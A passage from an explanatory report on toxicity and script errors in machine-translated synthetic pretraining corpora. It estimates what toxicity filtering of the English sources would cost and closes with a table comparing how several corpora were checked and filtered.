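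The records can also show which sources cause the most problems. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat's automatic checks for text in the wrong script flagged 41% of Odia documents in an early sample but only 0.4% of Hindi ones. Some Kannada output contained Korean words. Many of the poor translations came from the part of the source collection made up of ordinary English web pages. A developer could likewise break down a toxicity detector's results by language and source.

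MultiSynt/MT could also be used to test whether toxicity comes from the source text or the translation system, though nobody seems to have done this. For some languages, it contains translations of the same documents by two or three systems. If a detector flags only one translation of a document, the system that produced it may have added the toxicity, and if it flags all of them, the toxicity more likely came from the source. This could give a rough estimate of how much toxicity translation adds to ordinary web text, which the studies of HolisticBias and FLORES-200 don't provide. People would still have to check a sample, because the detector makes mistakes and the systems may share some errors.

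An identifier helps only after someone finds the first bad document, and deleting text doesn't change models already trained on it. Idahl and colleagues also warn that later web crawls may pick up their corpus and feed it into new translation systems. They label it as synthetic for this reason, but a copy on another website may lose the label.

### What a toxicity filter would cost

The developers of Apertus and Common Corpus already have toxicity classifiers for natural text. The Apertus classifiers cover nine languages, none of them Indian, so they could not check the output of BhashaKritika or the NVIDIA and AI4Bharat corpus. But they do cover English, so they could check the English sources of most of the text in these synthetic corpora.

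Checking that source would take a tiny fraction of the compute needed to translate it. At the speed reported for Celadon, the Common Corpus classifier, checking the 155 million English documents behind MultiSynt/MT would take about 130 hours, or about 1,300 hours if the documents were ten times as long as those samples. Idahl and colleagues used about 3.1 million GPU hours for the Tower+ translations alone.

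Removing the top 5% of the English documents before translation, as the Apertus developers did, would save about 155,000 of those hours, if the removed documents were of average length. It would also remove 7.75 million documents from all 36 languages, many of them harmless. A more cautious developer could translate everything and store the English toxicity score next to the identifier. Users of the Maltese or Icelandic text could then choose their own threshold without a detector in either language. They would still need to check some translations for added toxicity.

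The table compares the synthetic corpora, including the two earlier ones by Doshi and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues:

| Corpus | How developers made it | Checks before | Checks after | Discarded | Remaining toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and colleagues' translations (2024) | Translated web text in English, Hindi and Gujarati with IndicTrans2 | Toxic-word list on crawled pages | Perplexity | Up to about half in Hindi | Not measured |
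| TransWebEdu (2025) | Translated educational English web pages into nine languages | Educational score; no toxicity check reported | No toxicity check reported | No figure | Not measured |
| BhashaKritika (2025) | Had models write new documents in ten Indian languages, and translated others | Educational score and subject for English sources; no toxicity check reported | Language, length, repetition, adult words, perplexity, quality; bias test in Hindi | 1.45% to 4.80% | No figure after filtering |
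| FineTranslations (2026) | Translated web text from over 500 languages into English with Gemma 3 | Quality scores where available; early classification of toxic or spam-like text | Formatting | No figure in InfoQ's account | No figure in InfoQ's account |
| MultiSynt/MT (2026) | Translated English web pages into 36 languages with several systems | Quality score; no toxicity check reported | No toxicity check reported | No figure | No figure reported |
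| Nemotron-Pretraining-Indic-v1 (2026) | Translated English text, much of it synthetic, into 22 Indian languages | Selection by source and length; no toxicity check reported | Gemma 4 as judge, with rewriting in 12 languages; no toxicity check reported | About 5% of the English text in the 12 larger languages | No figure reported |
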